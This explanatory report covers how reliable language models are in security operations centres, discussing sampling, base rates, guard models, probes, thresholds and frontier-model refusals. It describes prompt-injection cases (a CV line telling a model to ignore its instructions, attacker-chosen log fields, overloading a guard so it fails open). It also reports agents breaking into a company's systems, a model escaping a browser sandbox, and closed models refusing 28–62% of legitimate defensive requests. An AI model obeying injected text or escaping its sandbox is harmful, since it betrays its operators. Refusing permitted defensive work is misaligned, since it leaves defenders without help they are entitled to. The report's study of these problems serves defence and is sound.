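# Guardrails, fine-tuned small models and deterministic behaviour in security applications

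## What reliability means in security work

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, investigates suspicious activity, and responds. Large companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure run their own SOC or hire one as a service. SOCs have begun to use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, for parts of this work. The models are quick and can handle almost any text format, but they also make mistakes, refuse some legitimate requests, and can give different answers to the same question. People use "reliable" to mean at least four different properties, so whether a SOC can rely on a model depends on which one is meant.

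### The work, and where models enter it

Security analysts work mostly from alerts. Sensors on laptops, servers and network links record events, and detection rules turn the suspicious ones into alerts. Analysts see these in the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects alerts centrally and makes them searchable. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work is usually divided. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, which means deciding which are real and need investigation. Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for attackers. Long runs of false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which analysts start to suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity score. A careful attacker can exploit these habits to avoid being noticed.

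Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and collected 15 uses for language models. In triage, a model could compare a new alert with old ones and recommend an action. In threat intelligence, a model summarises the many reports that arrive each day about attackers and their tools. In incident response, where the aim is to contain an attack, one company with more than 150,000 employees already uses a model on "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Engineers also use models to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

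The interviewees liked the models for writing reports and summarising intelligence, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," said one, who tests their own organisation's defences by attacking them. These are opinions from volunteers, who were probably more interested in the technology than their colleagues.

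### How a model produces a verdict

The dice are close to literal. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which the operator can often set. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

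Suppose a model is analysing an alert and has just written "Verdict:". At temperature 1, the next token has a 60% chance of being "benign", a 30% chance of being "malicious" and a 10% chance of being "uncertain", so ten runs on the same alert will give "benign" about six times. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token instead of sampling at random, though in practice the output can still vary a little because of how servers do arithmetic.

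If the alert was malicious, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero makes the system more consistent but less accurate on this alert, because it goes from being right three times in ten to being wrong every time. In longer answers, each sampled token also becomes input for all the later ones, so one different word early in an investigation can change the rest of it.

### Four properties

A system is correct if its verdicts match the facts. It is repeatable if the same input to the same system always gives the same output. It is bounded if something limits what it can do, whatever the model writes. It is robust if it keeps working when an adversary chooses the input. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

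*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents, programs in which a model calls tools over several steps, often failed tasks they had solved on another run. The study ran 15 models as agents five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of customer service, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Across models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Neither benchmark covers security work, so the findings apply to it only by analogy, but there is no obvious reason why agents would be more consistent at analysing logs than at handling refunds.

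A system can also be repeatable and wrong, as an example from alert triage shows. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B an alert and a short summary of network logs, and it labelled every case benign, whether or not there was an attack, according to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*. This result is perfect on a measure of consistency alone. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore gets 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0.

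A model that can only comment on a ticket is bounded. Its comments may be wrong or change from run to run, but it cannot lock an account or delete a file. How tight the bound has to be depends on the worst thing the system can do, and practitioners disagree about where to set it. One analyst in the interviews thought automated response was too risky. Another thought delay was riskier, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

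A system can be robust without being correct or repeatable. For example, a lottery could pick one alert in fifty for human review without looking at its content. Nothing an attacker writes would change the odds, but the lottery would miss nearly every real attack.

Robustness needs a separate term because of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in the material a model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. SQL injection, the older attack, puts a database command into a web form, and programmers can prevent it because a database has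 separate channels for commands and data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next token.

Web addresses, browser identification strings, email headers and attempted usernames all end up in a SOC's logs, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that an attacker can choose every one of them before a model sees it. A triage model could therefore do well on last year's alerts and fail against the first intruder who logs in under a username that reads like a note from an administrator. Good results on ordinary input are weak evidence of reliability here because attackers, unlike ordinary faults, adapt. Rabanser and colleagues do not include attacks in their study, and use "robustness" to cover tool errors, changed data formats and reworded instructions.

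### Precision, recall and the base rate

Correctness needs more than one number, because a triage system can be wrong in two ways that cost very different amounts. It can escalate something harmless, which wastes an analyst's time, or dismiss an attack, which nobody may look at again. Write TP for malicious alerts that the system flags and FN for those it misses, FP for harmless alerts that it flags and TN for those it correctly leaves alone. Then:

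- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are truly malicious.
- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly malicious items that the system flags.
- **False-positive rate** = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.

The same definitions serve for vulnerability finding, with "vulnerable" in place of "malicious".

A tool with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate can still flag mostly harmless alerts. If a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and 20 are malicious, the tool catches 19 of the 20 attacks but also flags about 200 of the 9,980 harmless alerts. Only about one in eleven flagged alerts is an attack.

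| | False-positive rate 2% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious alerts caught | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| False alarms per day | about 200 | about 10 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 66% |
| Analyst hours at 12 alerts an hour | about 18 | about 2.4 |

The working speed in the last row comes from *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022). The tool spots attacks equally well in both columns. The whole difference comes from how it treats harmless alerts, which outnumber malicious ones 499 to 1.

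*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a hypothetical small installation with a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. By Bayes' theorem, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that no one would bother to react to them. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system's usefulness more than the detection rate does.

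His base rate was an assumption, but Yang, Chen and colleagues measured one in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using four years of network alerts (2018 to 2022) from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were related to successful attacks. Roughly half were benign triggers, in which a rule had correctly matched an event that turned out to be legitimate. At that base rate, the 10,000 alerts in the example would contain one malicious alert, and the tool's precision would fall to about 0.5% in the first column and 9% in the second. This is one research network with unusually open access, and other counts are quite different. SC Media reports that the security company Arctic Wolf put false alarms at 71% of the alerts its customers received in a year. The difference is probably because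 much of the noise had been filtered out before the alerts reached customers. Recall and the false-positive rate can in principle carry over from one network to another, but precision does so only if the base rate is also the same.

Yang and colleagues also warn that a triage tool's recall covers only attacks that raised alerts. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the eleven successful attacks in the period they studied, so a tool with perfect recall would still have missed those four.

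A vendor who reports "accuracy", the share of all verdicts that are right, hides most of this. The tool in the first column is 98% accurate, but a program that dismisses every alert unread is 99.8% accurate. Erbacher argues that the field should not use accuracy at all, because it gives correctly ignoring a harmless packet the same weight as catching an attack. He also found researchers using "false alarm rate" for several different formulas. Three of them, applied to the same tool, give 2% (the false-positive rate), 91% (false alarms as a share of all alarms) and 5% (missed attacks as a share of attacks), so a "false alarm rate" means little without its formula.

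A low workload for analysts can mislead in the same way. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triage 1,247 alerts using five different ways of organising an investigation. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The approach that appeared to save analysts the most work ran three investigations per alert and took the majority verdict. It sent analysts only 8.5% of alerts, but missed 54.2% of the attacks. Voting reduces the effect of chance variation between runs, but it does not help when most runs make the same mistake. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. The five approaches were also the baseline for the researchers' own system, which they report missed only 3.1% of attacks. Attacks made up 18% of the sample, and nearly all were scans of web servers, so the precision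 figures are a poor guide to performance in a working SOC.

### Many steps and many attempts

An investigation is a chain of steps such as choosing a query, running it, interpreting the result and choosing the next query. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. For the chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

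Real steps are not independent, and this can raise or lower reliability. A later step may catch an earlier error, which is why designers add a stage where the model reviews its own work. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, one such stage corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors. The model reviewed its decisions using mostly the same evidence it had already seen, so it had little new information to correct them with.

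Reliability over repeated attempts also depends on whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. Researchers write pass@k for the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts and pass^k for the chance of succeeding in all k. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the first is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and the second is pᵏ. If p is 90%, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 59%. The gap comes entirely from inconsistency between attempts. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth scores 90% on both measures.

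Pass@k is often a good enough measure for vulnerability search, provided each candidate is easy to check, because one confirmed flaw makes up for several failed runs. Unattended triage needs a high pass^k, since nobody is there to pick out the good run. Pass@k also applies to attackers, who need only one attempt to succeed. If a filter stops 99% of injection attempts, the probability that at least one of a hundred independent attempts gets through is about 63%.

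### Three ways to constrain a model

Guardrails are checks outside the main model's reasoning that limit its inputs, outputs or actions. They are meant mostly to keep the system bounded, and to some extent to make it robust. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on data chosen for a domain or task, and is meant to improve correctness. The small models discussed here have up to about 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an organisation can run them on its own hardware. Deterministic behaviour means fixing the output format, making the computation repeat exactly and leaving some decisions to ordinary program code. It is meant to make the system repeatable and, where the code holds the permissions, to keep it bounded as well.

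Robustness does not fit neatly into any of the three. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does. He advises focusing on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do after a successful injection, and not using language models for any job that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

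## Guard models that screen inputs and outputs

A guard model is a classifier, often itself a small language model, that labels text as allowed or forbidden. An input guard checks a request before the main model reads it, and an output guard checks the answer before a person or program acts on it. A guard is meant to stop a prompt injection from working, whereas the limits that David C recommends contain the damage after one has worked. But a guard is a statistical model too, so it lets some harmful text through and blocks some harmless text.

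### The path of one request

When an analyst pastes a suspicious email into an assistant and asks for a summary, the input guard's response depends first on a written taxonomy of what it should catch. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Its taxonomy has seven domains, including prompt injection, theft of sensitive information and misuse of tools, which are divided into 185 variants, 160 for requests and 25 for answers. The taxonomy leaves out pornography and violence because the guard protects agents, where the harm comes from the system's actions.

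*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses a taxonomy called a constitution, which lists permitted topics as well as forbidden ones. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and common medications. Listing permitted topics is meant to limit over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests.

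Next, the developers need labelled examples, and they mostly have language models write them. Li and colleagues gave 74 open models a description of each variant and asked for pairs of similarly worded texts, one risky and one harmless. One pair might contain a demand to ignore all previous instructions and a request to ignore the user's last question and change the subject. Such pairs discourage the guard from treating the word "ignore" alone as suspicious. Two larger models then checked the labels, and a translation model extended the set to 133 languages. This produced about 935,000 example requests, 54% of them harmless, and 274,000 example answers.

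The trained guard gives each new text a score between 0 and 1 for each domain. For one request that combined an injection with the theft of passwords, SingGuard's scores were above 0.97 in three domains and below 0.001 in the other two. The scores depend on the mix of malicious and harmless examples in training, so they can't be read directly as probabilities in real traffic. If a well-calibrated guard was trained on one malicious text for every three harmless ones, a score of 0.5 is about three times as common among malicious texts as among harmless ones. In traffic where one request in 500 is malicious, the odds that a request with that score is malicious are about 3 to 499, a probability of about 0.6%.

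Finally, ordinary code compares the scores with a threshold. In their tests, Li and colleagues flagged a text if any domain scored above 0.5. The code can then pass, block or rewrite the text, for instance by blanking out a password that an output guard found in an answer.

Attackers can choose some of the text that appears in a SOC's logs. If the guard silently dropped every alert that contained an injection, an intruder could suppress alerts by planting injections in the logs. The guard should therefore keep blocked alerts from the model and send them to a person.

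### Three designs and what they cost

The slowest guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In this mode, SingGuard takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per text on a single Nvidia A100 processor. ARBITER, the guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), writes even more. To avoid settling too early on one reading of an ambiguous request, it argues for the most plausible harmless reading, then for the most plausible harmful one, and then compares the two.

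Written reasoning gives a reviewer something to check, but the gain in accuracy can be small. Guard developers usually report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On requests from its developers' own test set, the largest SingGuard model reached an F1 of 97.0% with reasoning and 96.4% without. Reasoning helped more with identifying the risk domain, raising the average F1 from 87.4% to 91.5%. Islam and colleagues note that guards with reasoning do not consistently beat guards without it, and that a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

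A faster design adds a classification head, a small network that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score. The guard reads the text once and writes nothing. The head takes the vector **e** that the model has computed for the last token, and calculates

**h** = ReLU(LayerNorm(W₁**e** + b₁)), **z** = W₂**h** + b₂

where LayerNorm rescales the values and ReLU sets negative ones to zero. In SingGuard **h** has 64 entries and **z** has two, one for "risky" and one for "not risky", which the program converts into a probability. This takes 45 to 57 milliseconds, depending on the size of the model. The developers train each head separately and leave the language model underneath unchanged, so they can add a head for a new risk without disturbing the others. Going from 5 heads to 50,000 added about 9 milliseconds.

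Other designs fall in between. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) replaces ARBITER's written arguments with 32 learned placeholder tokens, which the guard processes in one pass before writing a short verdict. The resulting guard ran 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER on single requests and 10.9 times as fast on batches of 50. A separate component can write an approximation of the missing arguments later if a reviewer asks for them.

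The cheapest design, a probe, needs no separate guard model. While the main model reads and writes, it computes internal values called activations, and a probe takes a weighted sum of these at each token:

p = σ(w·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, w and b are the learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. They smooth the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a block.

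A probe needs access to the main model's activations. A company that rents its model over the internet normally cannot see them, so it depends on the provider to run the probe. A SOC that hosts an open model can train its own probe, but must retrain it whenever it changes the model.

These differences add up over an agent's many steps. A guard that checks the input and output of each step in a 20-step investigation makes 40 checks. Together, these would take between 2.4 and 4.8 minutes with SingGuard's written reasoning, about two seconds with its classification heads, and almost no additional time with a probe.

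### How well SingGuard does

Ant Group released four SingGuard models in July 2026, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. All four scored an F1 of at least 94% on two test sets the developers built, one of requests and one of answers. On a third set, which the developers adapted from five public collections of attacks on agents, the scores fell to between 88% and 91%. The best of ten rival guards reached 85%.

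These numbers are less impressive than they look, because about two thirds of the texts in the third set are risky. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 81%. The published precision and recall also imply a false-positive rate, which Li and colleagues do not report:

| 9-billion-parameter SingGuard, classification mode | Recall | Precision | Implied false-positive rate |
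|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own requests | 98.7% | 94.1% | about 5% |
| Requests from public attack collections | 98.9% | 84.7% | about 37% |

By the same calculation, seven of the ten rivals wrongly flag an even larger share of the harmless texts in the third set. These texts come from collections of attacks, so they probably look more suspicious than ordinary requests, and the rate should be lower in a working system. But even a 5% rate would wrongly block about 500 requests a day in a system that handles 10,000.

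The comparison with rivals also favours SingGuard. Six of the ten rivals were general content-safety guards, which look for things like hate speech, so they unsurprisingly missed many attacks on agents. Seven language models voted on the test labels, and two of them had also checked the labels in SingGuard's training data. If SingGuard learned to label as those two models do, it would gain some points for agreeing with them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that testing on their own material may have inflated the results. The models are public, so other researchers can check the results.

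Guards are generally less accurate on kinds of attack missing from their training data. Their accuracy also falls when only the source of the text changes. The faster guard by Islam and colleagues scored 88.9% on test requests from the dataset they trained it on, but 69.3% on requests from another dataset.

SingGuard also judges each text separately, so it cannot detect an attack that becomes visible only over several turns. Its developers compared their taxonomy with three lists of risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The taxonomy covered 8 of 10 risks to language-model applications, but only 8 of 17 threats to agents.

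### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold blocks less legitimate work but lets more attacks through. The table shows this for an invented guard that receives 10,000 requests a day, 20 of them malicious. The guard's scores, converted to log-odds with ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s, follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 2. The curve for harmless requests is centred on −4, and the one for malicious requests on +4.

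| Threshold | Malicious requests caught, of 20 | Harmless requests blocked, of 9,980 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0 | about 1,830 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | about 230 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 16.3 | about 10 | 63% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lets through about 220 more legitimate requests a day, but also about three more attacks. Which setting is better depends on what a missed attack can do. A threshold of 0.9 may be sensible if the main model can only write summaries, but three more missed attacks a day may be far too many if it can run commands.

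F1 can rise while a guard becomes much less usable. Li and colleagues trained classification heads for Meta's Llama Guard 3, an older guard with 8 billion parameters. On their own test requests, its recall rose from 53% to 94% and its F1 from 68% to 85%. Their figures imply that its false-positive rate also rose, from about 2% to about 23%. F1 improved despite this because nearly half of the test requests were malicious. In a SOC assistant, where almost every request is legitimate, the guard would block nearly a quarter of requests.

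A safer procedure is to fix the acceptable number of false alarms first. Sharma and colleagues set limits on how much harmless text their classifiers could flag, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Under one limit, the guard could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on real multi-turn conversations.

### Refusal rates in production

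Sharma and colleagues designed an early version of Anthropic's guard without such a limit, making it as hard to defeat as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For a later version, they permitted more topics, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. This version stopped over 95% of a set of attack attempts, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The increase in refusals is approximate because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

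Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for flagged exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for flagged exchanges | 3.5% | 0.050% |

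The first row is a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the earlier 0.38%. The fortyfold reduction in compute that Cunningham and colleagues report is for the last row relative to the second. Most of the reduction comes from running the more compute-intensive classifier only on the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags. The probe can be oversensitive because its flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

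A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, is an average over everything people ask a chatbot. If a topic made up 0.1% of traffic, a guard could refuse half the requests about it and still refuse only 0.05% overall. Both papers contain hints that false alarms vary by topic. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false alarms was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did. These guards cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than hacking, so neither paper gives a rate for security work.

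### Eighteen guards on one test

Most of these figures come from the guards' own developers. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards built by other organisations, ranging from 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Their August 2026 benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them harmful. They had four models respond and kept 5,000 examples that included both an answer and a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models write before answering. A trace can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal.

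The guards had an average F1 of 76% on prompts, 71% on answers and 66% on reasoning traces. Wu and colleagues single out two as having the best balance between the two kinds of error:

| Guard | Text it judged | False-positive rate | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Reasoning traces | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Answers | 14.8% | 10.6% |

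Most of the other guards made mainly one kind of error. Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 blocked a lot of harmless text. WildGuard, NemotronGuard, OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard and three other versions of Llama Guard mostly erred by letting harmful text through. An organisation that swaps one guard for another and keeps the default settings may therefore change its security policy without meaning to.

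PolyGuard's 9.1% figure matters because the harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, rather than from texts designed to look suspicious.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether guards that explain their verdicts point to the right part of the text. The highest score for overlap between the words a guard cited and the words annotators had marked was 15%. The scoring may partly explain this low result, since an explanation in full sentences contains many words that no annotator would mark. But the result is another reason not to treat a guard's explanation as evidence. The labels also have limits, because three language models voted on them and people checked only the examples for which no model in the majority had quoted its evidence exactly.

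### Why security text is hard

A defender's malware report and an attacker's request share much of their vocabulary. An analyst might paste in a ransomware report and ask for a rule to detect it. The report would name the vulnerability, list the commands the attackers ran and explain how they moved between machines. SingGuard has one domain for requests that seek malware or attack procedures and another for answers that contain dangerous commands, which a good incident summary may have to quote.

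Training on pairs of similar texts helps if the wording shows which one is harmless. Often it doesn't. "Explain how this exploit works" can come from an analyst or an intruder, and a guard that sees only those words must give both the same score. If a share q of the people who send that sentence are attackers, no threshold can bring the error rate on it below q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. On a public chatbot q may be substantial. In a SOC where every user has logged in with a company account it is close to zero, and blocking the question is nearly always a mistake. (The main model may also refuse it, even if the guard lets it through.)

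SingGuard gives a separate score for each domain, so a SOC could use a high threshold for questions about attack techniques and a low one for prompt injection. This would be fairly imprecise, though, because the best SingGuard model had an average F1 of only 76% at identifying the domain on the public attack collections, even after its developers left out one domain with just two examples.

XSTest is a well-known test for this kind of over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about ending a Python process, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. A guard that reacts to single words will do badly on it. SingGuard's developers, Anthropic, and Wu and colleagues all measured false alarms on other material, so these guards can't be compared by XSTest score.

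Even a perfect XSTest score would be weak evidence of how a guard performs in security work. A guard that blocks none of 250 harmless prompts could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), which is 24 times Anthropic's refusal rate in production. More importantly, many of the alarming words in XSTest have an innocent meaning, such as "kill" when it refers to stopping a computer process. In a malware report, "exploit" means an actual exploit, and the request is legitimate because of how the reader will use the answer. XSTest has no logs, malware code or incident reports, and neither SingGuard's tests nor TRACE used a SOC's own text.

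A SOC can fill this gap itself by running a guard in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic but blocks nothing. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month before reporting their 0.05%. If the guard flags none of 3,000 past requests that analysts know are legitimate, its false-positive rate on such requests is probably below 0.1%.

### When the guard does not answer

A guard can crash, become overloaded or take too long, so the program that calls it needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when the limit passes. According to Li and colleagues, the limit is typically about 100 milliseconds for live traffic. The system can either fail open, which lets the text through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it.

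If a guard times out on 0.5% of 10,000 alerts a day, failing open sends 50 alerts a day to the model unscreened. If the timeouts are random, the risk is small, because only one malicious text in 200 goes unscreened and most guards miss more than that anyway. But an attacker who can overload the guard can cause timeouts at will, and failing open then lets them bypass it.

Failing closed sends the same 50 alerts to analysts, who need about four hours to review them at 12 an hour, which is tolerable on a normal day. If the guard is down completely, all 10,000 alerts arrive at once, possibly in the middle of an attack. Agents are more exposed to guard failures because they call the guard so often. With 40 checks per investigation and a guard that answers 99.9% of checks in time, about 4% of investigations would stop partway.

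Whether a system should fail open or closed when its guard times out depends on what the system will do next. Failing open, with a visible warning, may be acceptable for a summary that an analyst will read alongside the original log. A system that is about to lock an account, run a command or send data outside the company should fail closed, and permission checks in ordinary code should apply whether or not the guard responds. A backup guard can reduce the number of timeouts, but it should run on separate hardware. Choosing a smaller model gains little speed, since SingGuard's smallest model is only about 12 milliseconds faster than its largest.

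The connection between a guard and the rest of the system can also fail, even when the guard works. When Anthropic paid outside testers to attack its classifiers, one of them seemed to have defeated the system completely. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. That is more than enough for a password or a working command.

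## When a frontier model refuses legitimate security work

A SOC that runs its own guard model can change the threshold if the guard blocks too much. It cannot do this with most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Their developers usually offer them only as an online service and decide what the service refuses.

In July 2026, a model's refusal hindered a real investigation. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bianco (2026) recounts in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's threat research group Talos, that Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help analyse the attack. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), delayed the company's response.

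### Guardrails that the customer cannot change

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of guardrails around GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that September. OpenAI trains the model to decline some requests, runs classifiers on the service, and looks for abuse afterwards. It treats accounts it considers higher risk more strictly. A separate monitor checks for signs that the model is exceeding its authority. If this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the task came through the API, which companies use to connect their own programs to the model, the task stops. OpenAI warns that these interruptions can affect long-running agents and work with no obvious link to security.

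Anthropic sorts security requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, according to IT Brief New Zealand. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocks requests in the first two groups. The service then redirects the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

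Most refusals now seem to come from the service rather than the model. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) recorded 5,614 refusals across seven closed models, and 99.5% were filter blocks or switches to an older model. Rewriting the model's instructions is therefore unlikely to help much.

### The same steps for attack and defence

Saebo and colleagues use a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP to show how security work gradually becomes attack. An analysis explains how poor error handling lets PHP write data outside its allotted memory. A proof of concept shows that the flaw is real by giving PHP an input that crashes it. An exploit uses the flaw to take control of a server.

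A defender may want the proof of concept to check whether a patch worked, while an attacker may want it as the first step towards an exploit. As with a guard model, the wording alone may not show which of them is asking, and the developer cannot see who owns the server. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) notes that even work on deliberately vulnerable test systems often sounds like an attack when described.

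Judging the risk of an answer instead of the user's intent is also difficult. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts use a four-level scale to rate how close each of 430 proofs of concept would bring someone to a working attack. When the researchers split the scale into safe and risky halves, pairs of experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky only 82% of the time.

Developers make their models refuse some security work mainly because the help would be worth more to attackers than to defenders. Anthropic makes this argument for the uses it prohibits, and an experiment by Saebo and colleagues supports it for the riskiest proofs of concept. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built working exploits for 15 of the 27 highest-risk tasks without a proof of concept, and for 26 with one.

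OpenAI justifies restricting Astra by citing the model's capabilities. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra broke out of a browser's protected environment and ran commands on the computer.

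OpenAI therefore gave full access first to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies OpenAI declined to name. The standard version refuses to write even proofs of concept, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI admits that this hinders defenders more than it ultimately intends. It has a reason to make defenders' work easier, since Fortune reports that it sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue.

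### Refusal rates on defensive tasks

*CyberDualEval* gives the most recent refusal rates. Most of its authors work at Columbia University or at depthfirst, a security company, so the study is not fully independent of the industry. They gave ten models 1,290 requests each and classed 587 of the requests as safe: 430 to find and explain a flaw in source code, and 157 for low-risk proofs of concept. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

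| Model | Safe requests refused | Code analysis refused | Low-risk proofs of concept refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | about 24% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | about 49% | 100% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published totals. Astra behaved almost exactly like a rule that allows analysis and blocks everything else. Opus 5.5 refused about half of the analysis requests, although Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code as open to everyone. However, the study counted a switch to an older model as a refusal, so some of these users would still have received an answer. The study also tested each request only once per model, so it cannot show how often a model would accept the same request on a second try.

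Models did not always refuse riskier requests more often. Opus 4.8, one of the two closed models that allowed some risky requests, refused 93% of low-risk proof-of-concept requests but only 76% of high-risk ones.

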